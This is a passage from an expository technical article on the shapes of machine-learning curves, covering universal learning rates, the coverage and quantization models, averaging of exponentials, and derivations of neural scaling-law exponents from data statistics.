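Bousquet and colleagues use a game between the learner and an opponent to work out which rate applies. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent then announces the true label. The opponent can choose either label as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels announced so far.

A Littlestone tree is a complete strategy for the opponent. Each node is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and every finite path down the tree fits some rule in the class. If a class has an infinitely deep Littlestone tree, the opponent can force a mistake in every round. For thresholds on a line, the opponent does this by always choosing the midpoint of the remaining interval.

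With whole-number thresholds, the learner can guess "below the threshold" until it is wrong. If it is first wrong at 100, the threshold is one of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner makes at most six more mistakes if it always sides with the majority of the remaining thresholds. An opponent who starts at a larger number can force more mistakes, but never infinitely many. A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. The last mistake may come late in an unlucky sample, so Bousquet and colleagues run the game strategy on several batches of data and combine the results.

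Another kind of tree, called a VCL tree, distinguishes classes with a 1/n rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates. The top node contains one input, each node on the next level contains two, each node on the third contains three, and so on, with a branch for every possible labelling of a node's inputs. If the tree is infinite, the class can still label some larger group of inputs in every way, however far down the tree you go. Thresholds fail at the second level because they cannot label two numbers in all four ways. No class with a finite VC dimension has an infinite VCL tree.

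A class with infinite VC dimension can still be learned quickly. Suppose that for every whole number k there is a company with k email addresses, and that all spam comes from some of the addresses of one unknown company. The VC dimension is infinite, so no worst-case guarantee exists. But the first spam email identifies the company and leaves a finite number of possibilities, so the class is learnable at an exponential rate.

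### Networks with binary and real-valued inputs

This theory developed partly in response to experiments. In 1990, Cohn and Tesauro's *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* compared binary and real-valued inputs, as mentioned earlier. In one task, a network without hidden units was trained to detect whether more than half of its 50 binary inputs were 1. In the matching task, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the network was trained to detect whether their sum was above 25. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of many training set sizes from 40 to 500 examples and fitted an exponential and a 1/n curve, both without a floor.

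The exponential fitted the binary task better, with an r² of 0.982, while the 1/n curve fitted the real-valued task better, with an r² of 0.996 against 0.943 for the exponential. Two harder tasks, in which an extra binary input could reverse the answer, gave the same pattern beyond 200 examples. On the harder binary task the r² was 0.994 for the exponential and 0.940 for 1/n, but a check with simulated noise did not establish which formula was right, and part of the curve fell more slowly than an exponential. Cohn and Tesauro dropped the runs that failed to fit their training data, which were between 4% and 13% of the total depending on the task.

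The split resembles the one between whole-number and real-valued thresholds. With 50 binary inputs there are finitely many rules, so the rate must eventually be exponential. But the finite-class proof does not explain why it was already exponential at a few hundred examples. A slight change to the weights gives a rule that is wrong on one of the 2^50 possible inputs, so ε is about 10^(−15), and the bound is useless until n is far larger than 10^15.

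Physicists' theories of the time predicted exponential curves if no rules had an error rate between zero and some positive value. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) found no evidence of such a gap. Their earlier paper had suggested that training might, for some reason, avoid the nearly perfect solutions, which would have the same effect as a gap.

In *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves* (1997), Dale Schuurmans showed that for classes of nested rules, such as thresholds, the rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite subset in which every two rules have another between them. Bousquet and colleagues' theorem extends this result to all classes.

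Gu and Takahashi (2000), in *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?*, used hypothesis testing to study the same experiments, with a theory meant for finite networks and training sets. Each example is a test that a wrong rule may fail, and a rule with error rate ε passes n tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. The curve looks exponential if most of the wrong rules that pass have similar error rates, and more like a power law if most of them have ever smaller error rates as n grows. So a curve can be exponential over the measured range even though some wrong rules have error rates close to zero.

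In *How bad may learning curves be?* (2000), Gu and Takahashi analysed an "ill-disposed" learner, which does worse than ordinary learners, so its error is an upper bound on theirs. They also extended the method to noisy examples, where it reduces the problem to a simpler one that is easy to simulate even when it can't be solved exactly.

### Exponential rates from a clear margin

A learning curve can be exponential even when the labels are noisy. Suppose 70% of emails of a certain kind are spam. After n emails of this kind, the learner's estimate of that share has an expected squared error of 0.21/n. But the learner chooses the wrong label for this kind only if at most half of the n emails were spam, and the probability of that is at most exp(−0.08·n). Going from 100 emails to 200 halves the expected squared error, while the bound on the probability of a wrong label drops from 0.0003 to 0.0000001.

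A margin condition requires the probability of each label to stay away from 50% for every input. In spam filtering, for example, it might require that the probability of spam is never between 30% and 70%. The learner then labels every input as well as possible once all its estimates are within 20 percentage points of the true probabilities. Bousquet and colleagues cite several proofs from 2005 to 2019 that common methods such as stochastic gradient descent can reach exponential rates under margin assumptions.

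The margin alone does not guarantee an exponential rate. If labels are right 70% of the time on both sides of an unknown threshold, the excess error falls only as 1/n, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. An exponential rate also requires a condition that helps the learner place the boundary, such as a label probability that varies smoothly with the input. A smooth probability cannot jump from 30% to 70%, so an empty gap must separate the two groups of inputs. In the extreme case, two equally common classes form tight, distant clusters, and a learner can copy the label of the nearest training example. It is wrong only if all n examples came from the other cluster, so its error is 2^(−n).

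### What noise does to the three rates

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theorem to sources with any amount of noise and classes without a perfect rule. The same trees separate the cases, but the excess error now has four possible rates.

| Class of rules | Best rate with a perfect rule | Best rate for any source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
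| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | exponential | just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | slightly faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

"Just short of exponential" means a learner can guarantee a rate such as exp(−n/ln n), or one even closer to exponential, but not exp(−c·n) itself. "Slightly faster than 1/√n" means the ratio of the excess error to 1/√n goes to zero on each source as n grows, but no single faster rate works for all sources.

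Finite classes still have an exponential rate, but it can take far more examples to appear. If ε is now the gap between the best error rate and the next best, the bound becomes 2M·exp(−ε²·n/2). With 1,024 rules and a gap of 0.01, the bound drops below 1 at about 152,000 examples instead of 690.

All these rates assume the best possible learner. The usual approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks any rule with the fewest training mistakes. On some classes, its error can fall arbitrarily slowly where a better learner's would fall exponentially. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) covers ERM's possible rates without noise, which include a fourth, (log n)/n. With noise, Hanneke and Xu found three rates in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025): exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

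A learner with the best worst-case rate can also be slower than necessary on a fixed source. Høgsgaard and colleagues showed that several averaging methods have the best worst-case rate for squared loss but don't reach the exponential rate that picking the best-fitting rule achieves. Q-aggregation achieves both rates for finite classes, but they proved that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable for countably infinite classes.

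The three-way split also holds for some problems with more than two labels. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) found it for an unlimited number of labels in a related framework, where the noisy case is still open. The split does not hold when the target is a number and the loss is the average distance between the prediction and the target. *Universal Rates for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) showed that infinitely many best rates are then possible, even without noise. For every power law with an exponent below 1, there is a class whose best rate is essentially that power law.

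### Why measured exponents can be near 0.1

The small exponents measured in large networks are consistent with these results. The theorem of Bousquet and colleagues describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and its constants can be so large that the guaranteed rate never appears in practice. For example, a network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000,000 different rules. This class is finite, so an exponential rate is guaranteed eventually. But if a perfect rule exists and the next best has an error rate of one in a million, the finite-class bound stays above 1 until about 11 trillion examples. Before that point, the learning curve can have almost any shape that the worst-case bounds allow.

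The arbitrarily slow case includes every power law, so a small exponent is also consistent with it. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) presents a toy model whose error falls as n^(−β), where β can be any positive number.

Most of the measurements also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Human text is unpredictable, so a language model has no perfect rule to find, and its usual score is log loss instead of the share of wrong labels. Hestness and colleagues increased the size of their networks along with the data, so the class of rules changed between points on the curve. The theorem describes only the best possible learner, and nobody has shown that ordinary training comes close to it.

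## How can the same learner show linear growth, exponential saturation or a power law?

The theorems of the previous section permit almost every shape, so they don't explain why a particular curve has its shape. A much simpler model helps explain this. Its learner always works the same way, but its curve can be nearly straight, exponential or a power law, depending on how often different situations occur and how many examples the learner has seen.

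### A learner that only remembers

Suppose a help-desk program learns to answer questions from a company's staff. The questions fall into K kinds, and kind k makes up a share p_k of them. Once one example of a kind has appeared in the training data, the program answers that kind correctly every time. It fails on all other kinds. After n independent examples, the chance that kind k has not yet appeared is (1 − p_k)^n, and the next question is of that kind with probability p_k, so

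expected error = sum over all k of p_k · (1 − p_k)^n.

Hutter arrived at this coverage model while looking for the simplest model whose error can fall as a power law with the small exponents seen in large networks. Novikov derives the same formula from a general account of how people, organisations and machines gain experience.

If all K kinds are equally common, the share of questions that the program handles correctly is

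1 − (1 − 1/K)^n, or about 1 − exp(−n/K).

With 1,000 kinds, the first example raises this share by 0.1 percentage points. The last column shows what the share would be if every later example raised it by the same amount.

| Training examples | Share handled correctly | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 500% |

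Nearly all of the first 100 examples show the program something new, so the curve starts almost straight. After 1,000 examples, the next one has only a 37% chance of being new, and the program learns nothing from repeats. Each new kind still adds exactly 0.1 points, but new kinds turn up less and less often. Seeing all 1,000 kinds takes about 7,500 examples on average, and 1,000 of those are spent waiting for the last kind. A researcher would report linear growth after measuring this program only up to 100 examples, but a saturating exponential after measuring it up to 5,000.

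### Rare situations produce a power law

Questions to a real help desk are not equally common. A few come up every day and a great many come up once a year. Suppose the list of kinds is endless and the shares fall as a power of the rank:

p_k = a · k^(−(1+β)),

where β is positive and the constant a makes the shares add up to 1. After n examples, the program has probably met the kinds whose share is well above 1/n and missed those whose share is well below it. Setting p_k equal to 1/n puts the boundary near rank (a·n)^(1/(1+β)). The total share of all kinds beyond a given rank is proportional to that rank to the power −β, so

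error ∝ n^(−β/(1+β)).

Replacing the sum by an integral gives the constant too:

error ≈ a^(1/(1+β)) / (1+β) · Γ(β/(1+β)) · n^(−β/(1+β)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If β is 1, then a is 0.608, Γ(1/2) is 1.77 and the error is about 0.69/√n, which is 0.069 after 100 examples and 0.0069 after 10,000. The rough argument gives nearly the same answer. After 10,000 examples the boundary lies near rank 78, and the kinds beyond it make up 0.0078 of all questions.

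This curve is slower than the exponential because new kinds turn up less often, as before, and each one also improves performance less, since the common kinds appeared first. After 10,000 examples, one further example in 145 shows a new kind, and that kind accounts on average for one in 20,000 future questions.

The exponent β/(1+β) is always below 1. It is 1/3 when β is 0.5 and 0.09 when β is 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.28 for language models, which would require a β of about 0.39.

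An endless list can't make the error fall much faster than 1/n. Hutter shows that if the shares fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. If the shares fall even faster, the error is still above a constant divided by n for infinitely many n.

### A long list that ends

A real company has a finite number of kinds of question, K. The error therefore follows the power law until the program has encountered most of the rarest kinds, and then falls exponentially. The table compares the same learner in three environments. The shares in the last two columns are proportional to 1/k².

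| Training examples | 1,000 equally common kinds | 1,000 kinds, shares ∝ 1/k² | Endless list, shares ∝ 1/k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0063 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10^(−400) | 0.00019 | 0.00069 |
| 10,000,000 | below 10^(−4,000) | 0.00000011 | 0.00022 |

The finite list and the endless one give almost the same curve up to 10,000 examples, but the finite list's curve later drops to nearly zero. The rarest kind on that list makes up 0.6 of every million examples, so the drop comes at around 1.6 million examples.

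If the shares fall only as 1/k, the list of kinds must be finite, because the sum of 1/k is infinite. With 1,000 kinds, the program handles 50% of questions after 100 examples, 59% after 200, 68% after 400 and 76% after 800. Each doubling adds about nine points, so the same learner now shows log-linear growth.

### Changing the training mix changes the curve

The program's training examples can have a different mix from the questions it will face. If kind k has a share of q_k in training, the error becomes the sum of p_k · (1 − q_k)^n. With equal training shares this is (1 − 1/K)^n, whatever the mix of questions. Training on all 1,000 kinds equally often would therefore change the error from the third column of the table to the second, which is much higher with 100 examples but much lower with 10,000.

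Novikov calculates the best mix of training examples for four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases. With five examples, matching those shares gives a success rate of 82.9%, equal shares give 76.3%, and the best mix gives 84.2% by leaving out the rarest situation. With 20 examples, matching gives 97.6%, equal shares give 99.7%, and the best mix is only slightly better than equal shares. This assumes that the developer can sort examples into situations before training, which is easy for a help desk but hard for web text.

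### Words in a book

Hutter first checked the formula on artificial data. With β = 1, the predicted exponent was 0.500 and the fitted exponent was 0.501. With β = 0.1, both were 0.091. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that the model describes real data, because the artificial data were generated from the model.

For a more realistic test, Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and calculated the learning curve of a program that classifies words only by remembering those it has seen. A power law with an exponent of about 0.25 fitted the first 1,000 examples reasonably well. Later, the true error fell faster than the fitted curve, and eventually it fell exponentially.

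However, the formula doesn't explain the exponent of 0.25. Word frequencies in the book were close to 1/k, so β was about 0, and for that value the formula predicts no improvement. The limited length of the word list must have shaped this curve, much as in the 1/k example above. The curve's exponential ending is also weak evidence about language, because Hutter's list includes only the words in the sample of text. More than half of them appear only once, and a longer text would have added new ones.

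### Skills in place of situations

A program that only remembers can't add two numbers unless it has seen that exact sum. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, avoid this problem by counting skills instead of inputs. They suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or the procedure for addition. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and needs a threshold number of relevant examples, τ, to acquire it. If the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share p_k ∝ k^(−(1+β)) of predictions, n examples are enough for roughly the first (n/τ)^(1/(1+β)) quanta. The excess loss then falls with the same exponent as before, β/(1+β). A large τ also makes the curve less noisy, because it no longer depends on whether a rare case happened to appear once.

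Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial subtasks, each a small version of the lamp puzzle. The network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, were on. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with β = 0.4. On each subtask, the network made no visible progress for a while and then improved abruptly, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law.

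The theory predicted the shape of the curve better than its exponent. In runs with fresh examples at every step, the measured exponent was about 0.45, whereas the theory predicts 0.29. One reason is that the network learned rare subtasks sooner than their frequency suggested. Learning a subtask took a number of steps proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_k. Putting this into the model raises the predicted exponent to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. With fixed data sets that the network trained on repeatedly, the exponent was also well above the prediction when β was small, although the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect that they stopped training before the network had learned everything it could.

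*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) similarly found that language-model networks need fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences, which tend to come later in training. The largest one-layer models could eventually memorise a new sequence after a single presentation. A fixed threshold is therefore only a rough approximation, and when the threshold drops during training, the curve should be steeper than the formula predicts.

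### Do language models learn in quanta?

The quantization model also links two exponents that researchers measure separately. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent β, and as a power of the amount of data, with exponent β/(1+β). The data exponent should therefore be the smaller of the two. Kaplan and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.076, which implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they found 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, and they found 0.28. The refitted data exponent of 0.37 would require a size exponent of 0.59. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the model.

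*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. It also proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and steps are equal.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta directly in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. On some words, the loss dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. The theory can explain the gradual improvement if most predictions depend on many quanta, but a smooth process without quanta would explain it too. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

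They then tried to measure β. They took 10,000 words that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those for which training would adjust the network's weights in similar ways. If each group corresponds to a quantum, the group sizes should fall as a power of their rank. They expected a power of −1.08 and measured −1.24, which is within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the method isn't precise enough to test the theory. On the artificial subtasks, where the true power was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. An error of this size matters a great deal for the learning curve, since a power of −1.08 implies a data exponent of 0.07 and a power of −1.24 implies 0.19.

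Studies of factual recall give some indirect support. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) assumes that a language model can recall a fact once the fact is frequent enough for the model's size, and finds that recall rises with both topic frequency and model size. The fit depends on three separate power laws, but the data show only their combined effect.

### Averaging exponentials

A power law can also come from averaging exponential curves with different rates. Suppose two students start with the same error, and one halves it with every lesson while the other halves it every ten lessons. The first lesson removes 28% of their average error. The eleventh removes only 7% of what remains, even though each student's error still falls by the same percentage per lesson as before, because the fast student has almost no error left to remove.

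With many students whose learning rates vary in the right way, the average is exactly a power law. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, assume that each student's error is exp(−c·t) after t units of study, and that the rates c follow a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with a shape a and a scale b. The average error is then

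(1 + b·t)^(−a).

No other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, and the average remains exponential only if all the rates are identical. But quite different distributions give similar curves. If the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, the average error soon falls as 1/t. The slowest students determine the later part of the curve, so if every student's rate is above some positive minimum, the average eventually falls exponentially again.

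The coverage model is also a mixture of exponentials. The term for situation k is nearly p_k · exp(−p_k·n), so its rate is the situation's frequency. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total weight of the slow terms near rate zero matches that of a gamma distribution with shape β/(1+β), so the coverage model and the gamma mixture give the same exponent. If the list of situations is finite, it has a lowest frequency, so the curve ends in an exponential, as it does for a class with a slowest student.

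### The power law of practice

Psychologists argued for decades about this kind of average. People get faster at a task with practice, and by the 1980s many researchers accepted a "power law of practice", in which the time a task takes approaches its minimum as a power of the number of trials. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks from motor skills to problem solving. After averaging the results over participants, they found that the power law fit the data better than the exponential in every experiment.

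In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted individual people's curves instead of averages, treating each condition of each experiment separately. Across 17 data sets, an exponential fitted better for most participants and conditions, and they proposed abandoning the power law. Murre and Chessa simulated participants with perfectly exponential curves over 20 trials and widely varying rates. Averaging more than a few of these curves was enough to make a power law fit better, so averaging could easily have produced the earlier result.

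Two objections to the 2000 paper's repeal of the power law remained. The exponential might have fit better because its formula is more flexible. Many people also improve slowly at first, which worsens the fit of a power law more than that of an exponential because a power law starts so steeply. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with a method that penalises flexibility and with versions of both formulas that allow a slow start. Three of its four authors had also written the 2000 paper.

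| Best formula | Data sets (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Exponential with a slow start | 11 |
| Ordinary exponential | 4 |
| Power law with a slow start | 2 |
| Ordinary power law | 0 |

Both exceptions were mental arithmetic tasks, and one of them was nearly a tie. The power law also implied strange times for some individuals. For one person learning a long sequence of key presses, it estimated a typical time of 15.9 seconds on the first trial and 0.11 seconds after unlimited practice, while the exponential estimated 6.3 and 1.71 seconds.

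These experiments measured speed on repeated tasks, not errors on new cases, so they don't show that machine-learning curves are exponential. But they suggest that averaging could explain why Brumen and colleagues found power laws even for single classifiers on single data sets. A classifier's test error is already an average over test cases, some common and easy, others rare. Murre and Chessa likewise point out that a single student learning vocabulary can show a power law if each word has its own exponential curve.

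Averaging the error over time can also mislead, because it turns an exponential into a 1/n curve. For the help desk with 1,000 equally common kinds of question, the error after 10,000 examples is 0.0045%, but the average error over the whole run is 10% because it includes all the early mistakes. Averaging is still useful for smoothing a noisy curve, and Hutter shows that it leaves the exponent unchanged for slow power laws.

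### What the coverage model leaves out

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". Its most important omission is generalisation. Real inputs seldom repeat exactly, so a useful learner handles new ones by their similarity to old ones. One could group similar inputs into situations in advance, but a real learner's groups probably change as it sees more data, which would change the exponent. The quanta model allows for generalisation within a skill but not between skills. Michaud and colleagues note that some skills may depend on others, in which case the order of learning would not depend on frequency alone.

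Noisy labels would also change some of the curves. If a question sometimes comes with a wrong answer, the program needs more than one example to estimate which answer is most common. Hutter finds that, for squared loss, this noise turns the exponential curve of a finite list into a 1/n curve. A power law with an exponent below 1 keeps its exponent, because the extra error from noise shrinks faster than the error from unseen questions.

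Novikov adds forgetting by letting the learner master an unknown situation with probability w when it comes up, and forget a known one with probability u. If all situations are equally common, performance approaches w/(w+u) instead of 100%. If w is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the limit is 90%, and more examples of the same kind can't raise it.

Without forgetting, performance in this model can never get worse on average. Novikov concludes that a worsening curve requires either forgetting or a changing environment, but allows that other models might explain it differently. The peak in linear discriminant analysis is one counterexample, since it involves neither. Interference between situations could also make a learner worse, but this model can't represent it because each situation is either known or unknown.

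### The same curve from different causes

Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment. In the coverage model this is true by construction, since the learner never changes. But Novikov's more general model also contains a counterexample. Suppose all situations are equally common, but the learner becomes worse at mastering new ones as it goes along, so that its chance of success is proportional to the unmastered share to the power s. Its error is then

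(1 + s·r·n)^(−1/s),

where r is the initial rate of improvement. With s = 2, this is a power law with exponent 0.5, the same as for a perfect memory facing situations with β = 1. If the learner instead becomes better at mastering new situations in proportion to what it already knows, the curve is S-shaped.

Novikov's other main conclusion, that a curve's shape alone does not reveal how the learner works, is therefore safer. Rare situations, learners with different speeds, and a wide range of strengths among the patterns in the data can all produce the same power law. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) also warns that similar power laws can come from different statistical or computational limits.

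More detailed measurements can still distinguish some of these causes. If rare situations are the cause, the remaining errors should be concentrated in them, and training on all situations equally often should make the curve exponential. If the learner itself is slowing down, errors should be spread evenly over equally common situations, and collecting more examples of any particular kind would give no special advantage.

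## Where does the exponent of a neural network's power law come from?

We can calculate an exponent from the coverage model only if we already know which situations exist and how often each occurs. With other theories, we can calculate it from measurable properties of the data, such as the number of ways in which the inputs vary or the distance over which words in a text influence one another. Some of these calculations come close to the measured exponents. But the performance of networks also follows power laws when they are trained on artificial data that contain none, so power laws in the data can't be the only cause.

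### A small network with plenty of data

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat small and large networks separately. They call a network "variance-limited" when it has far more training examples than parameters. A sample of n examples differs from its source by about 1/√n, so training on it shifts the weights by a similar amount from those that unlimited data would produce. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of this shift, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/n.

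The argument assumes that the loss and the training procedure are smooth, and nothing else about the data or the network. Bahri and colleagues tested it on networks of roughly 1,000 parameters, across several architectures, data sets and loss functions, and found exponents very close to 1. An ideal learner with a fixed number of parameters to estimate has the same 1/n curve, though the small network's loss may level off at a higher value.

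### Filling the gaps between examples

A large network can fit all of its training examples exactly, so its errors come from the gaps between them. Bahri and colleagues call this regime "resolution-limited". More examples narrow the gaps at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Photographs of one face turning left and right and up and down may have a million pixels each, but two angles describe them all, so d is 2.

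With n examples spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new case to the nearest example is proportional to n^(−1/d). If the correct answer and the network's answer both change at a limited rate along the surface, the loss falls at least as fast as this distance. It usually falls faster. A network that interpolates in straight lines between examples makes errors proportional to the square of the distance, and squaring those errors gives

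excess loss ∝ n^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy loss has the same exponent, because its excess over the minimum also grows with the square of a small prediction error. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) had already derived an exponent of 4/d for the number of parameters by assuming that a network divides the surface into ever smaller regions and fits a linear formula in each.

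Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.28 for language models, which would imply a dimension of about 14. Halving the distance between examples would then take 2^14, or about 16,000, times as much data, and would divide the excess loss by 16. This may also explain why power laws can extend so far. Three halvings reduce the distance only by a factor of eight, but they cover a four-trillion-fold range of n.

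The formula assumes the labels have no noise. With noise, the network must average over several examples in each region, and the exponent resembles the one for smooth functions of many inputs, with d in place of the number of inputs. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/(2+d) for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if the target changes at a limited rate. With this exponent formula, 0.28 implies a dimension of only about 5. So we can't infer the dimension from a measured exponent without also knowing how smooth the target is and how noisy the labels are.

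Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last hidden layer. When a small random network generated the labels, 4/d predicted the exponents for model size well, and Bahri and colleagues found equally good agreement for the exponent in n. On real images, the relationship was less clear. For GPT-type language models, a size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because if the target has a simpler structure than a generic smooth function, 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. However, the lower limit here is 0.044, which is too far below 0.076 to be a useful prediction.

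Experiments on images suggest that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into fewer, broader classes, and the exponent hardly changed. Adding random noise to the pixels of the similar CIFAR-10 set changed the exponent considerably.

### From strong patterns to faint ones

The spectral account is easiest to see in kernel regression, which predicts the value of a new case from its similarity to the training cases. The similarity formula, called the kernel, splits any target into a series of patterns, usually ordered from broad trends to fine detail. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn.

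Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derive the learning curve from two power laws. If the eigenvalue of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−b) and the pattern's contribution to the target's variance falls as k^(−a), then

error ∝ n^(−min(a−1, 2b)).

After n examples, the method has learned roughly the first n patterns, and the remaining patterns contribute an error proportional to n^(−(a−1)). The other term, 2b, comes from small remaining errors in the strongest patterns, and it matters only when the faint patterns contribute very little. With a = 1.3 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.3. Practitioners often add a fixed penalty on complicated functions to reduce the effect of noise, but this slows the learning of faint patterns. With the penalty, the method learns only about n^(1/b) patterns, and the exponent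 drops to 0.2.

This applies to neural networks because a sufficiently wide network, with suitable initial weights and small training steps, behaves like kernel regression. In experiments by Bordelon and colleagues, the calculated curves matched those of wide networks on artificial data and on 8,000 handwritten digits. The theory can also predict other shapes of curve. With one common kernel and 20 random input variables, many patterns share the same eigenvalue, and the error fell in steps, with sharp drops near 20 and 210 examples.

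A smooth power law therefore depends on both spectra being power laws. Theorists usually assume they are, and call these assumptions source and capacity conditions, as *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) describes. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports that earlier work found the assumption reasonable for two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

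The spectral account overlaps with the geometric one. Bahri and colleagues point out that if a kernel has t derivatives on a d-dimensional surface, its kth largest eigenvalue must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)). In their model, the target's components fall at the same rate as the eigenvalues, so a kernel that just meets this limit gives an error proportional to n^(−t/d), where n is the number of training examples. With more dimensions, more patterns have similar strength, so the error falls more slowly as n grows.

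Both accounts are harder to apply to language. Tokens are separate symbols that don't obviously lie on a surface, and kernel regression uses a fixed set of patterns, whereas language models learn new ones during training.

### How much context can a language model use?

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent from two statistics of the text. They propose that a model with little training data can use only the last few tokens to predict the next one, because it can't yet tell real connections between distant tokens from coincidences. With more data, it can detect weaker connections and use more of the context.

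To measure these connections, they compare how often two tokens appear t places apart with how often this would happen by chance. If "castle" makes up one token in 1,000 and "princess" one in 500, chance alone would put them 20 places apart in two out of every million pairs of positions. If the true figure is five, the difference is three per million. A table of these differences for every pair of tokens is the covariance matrix at distance t. Its largest singular value measures the strongest association at that distance, and it falls roughly as

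strength ∝ t^(−β).

This β has nothing to do with the β of the coverage model. In a sample of n tokens, coincidences produce false associations with a strength of about 1/√n. A real association stands out only if it is stronger than that. Setting t^(−β) equal to n^(−1/2) gives the longest context the model can use:

usable context ∝ n^(1/(2β)).

The other statistic measures how much a longer context helps. H_t is the entropy of the next token for someone who knows the t tokens before it and the true probabilities. It falls towards a floor as

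H_t − floor ∝ t^(−γ).

Putting the usable context in place of t gives the learning curve:

excess loss ∝ n^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They counted token pairs to find β. They couldn't find H_t by counting, because almost every long context is unique, so they estimated it from the losses of well-trained models. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals for the measured exponents.

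| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, benefit of longer context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest training sets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, all training sets in the fit | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text and removes 20% of the excess loss. Ten times as much text removes 35%.

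The agreement is good, especially for a formula that nobody adjusted to fit the learning curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts downward as the fit includes larger training sets, until its range barely overlaps the predicted one. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context the model accepts, which may explain the drift. The WikiText test is weaker because its γ comes from only three points, and its correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change with more data.

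The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length t. Predictions from longer contexts should start to improve later, after an amount of data proportional to t^(2β), and eventually reach a lower loss. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves accordingly, they nearly coincided. For models based on the LLaMA design, the curves coincided best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 instead of the measured 0.88, although the overall exponent still fitted the prediction.

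The formula for the excess loss includes a floor, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the total loss. This understates γ and the learning curve's exponent by the same proportion, as long as both fits cover the same range of losses. The predicted exponent can therefore still be compared with the measured one, even if neither is the true exponent of the excess loss.

### The assumption of fast learning

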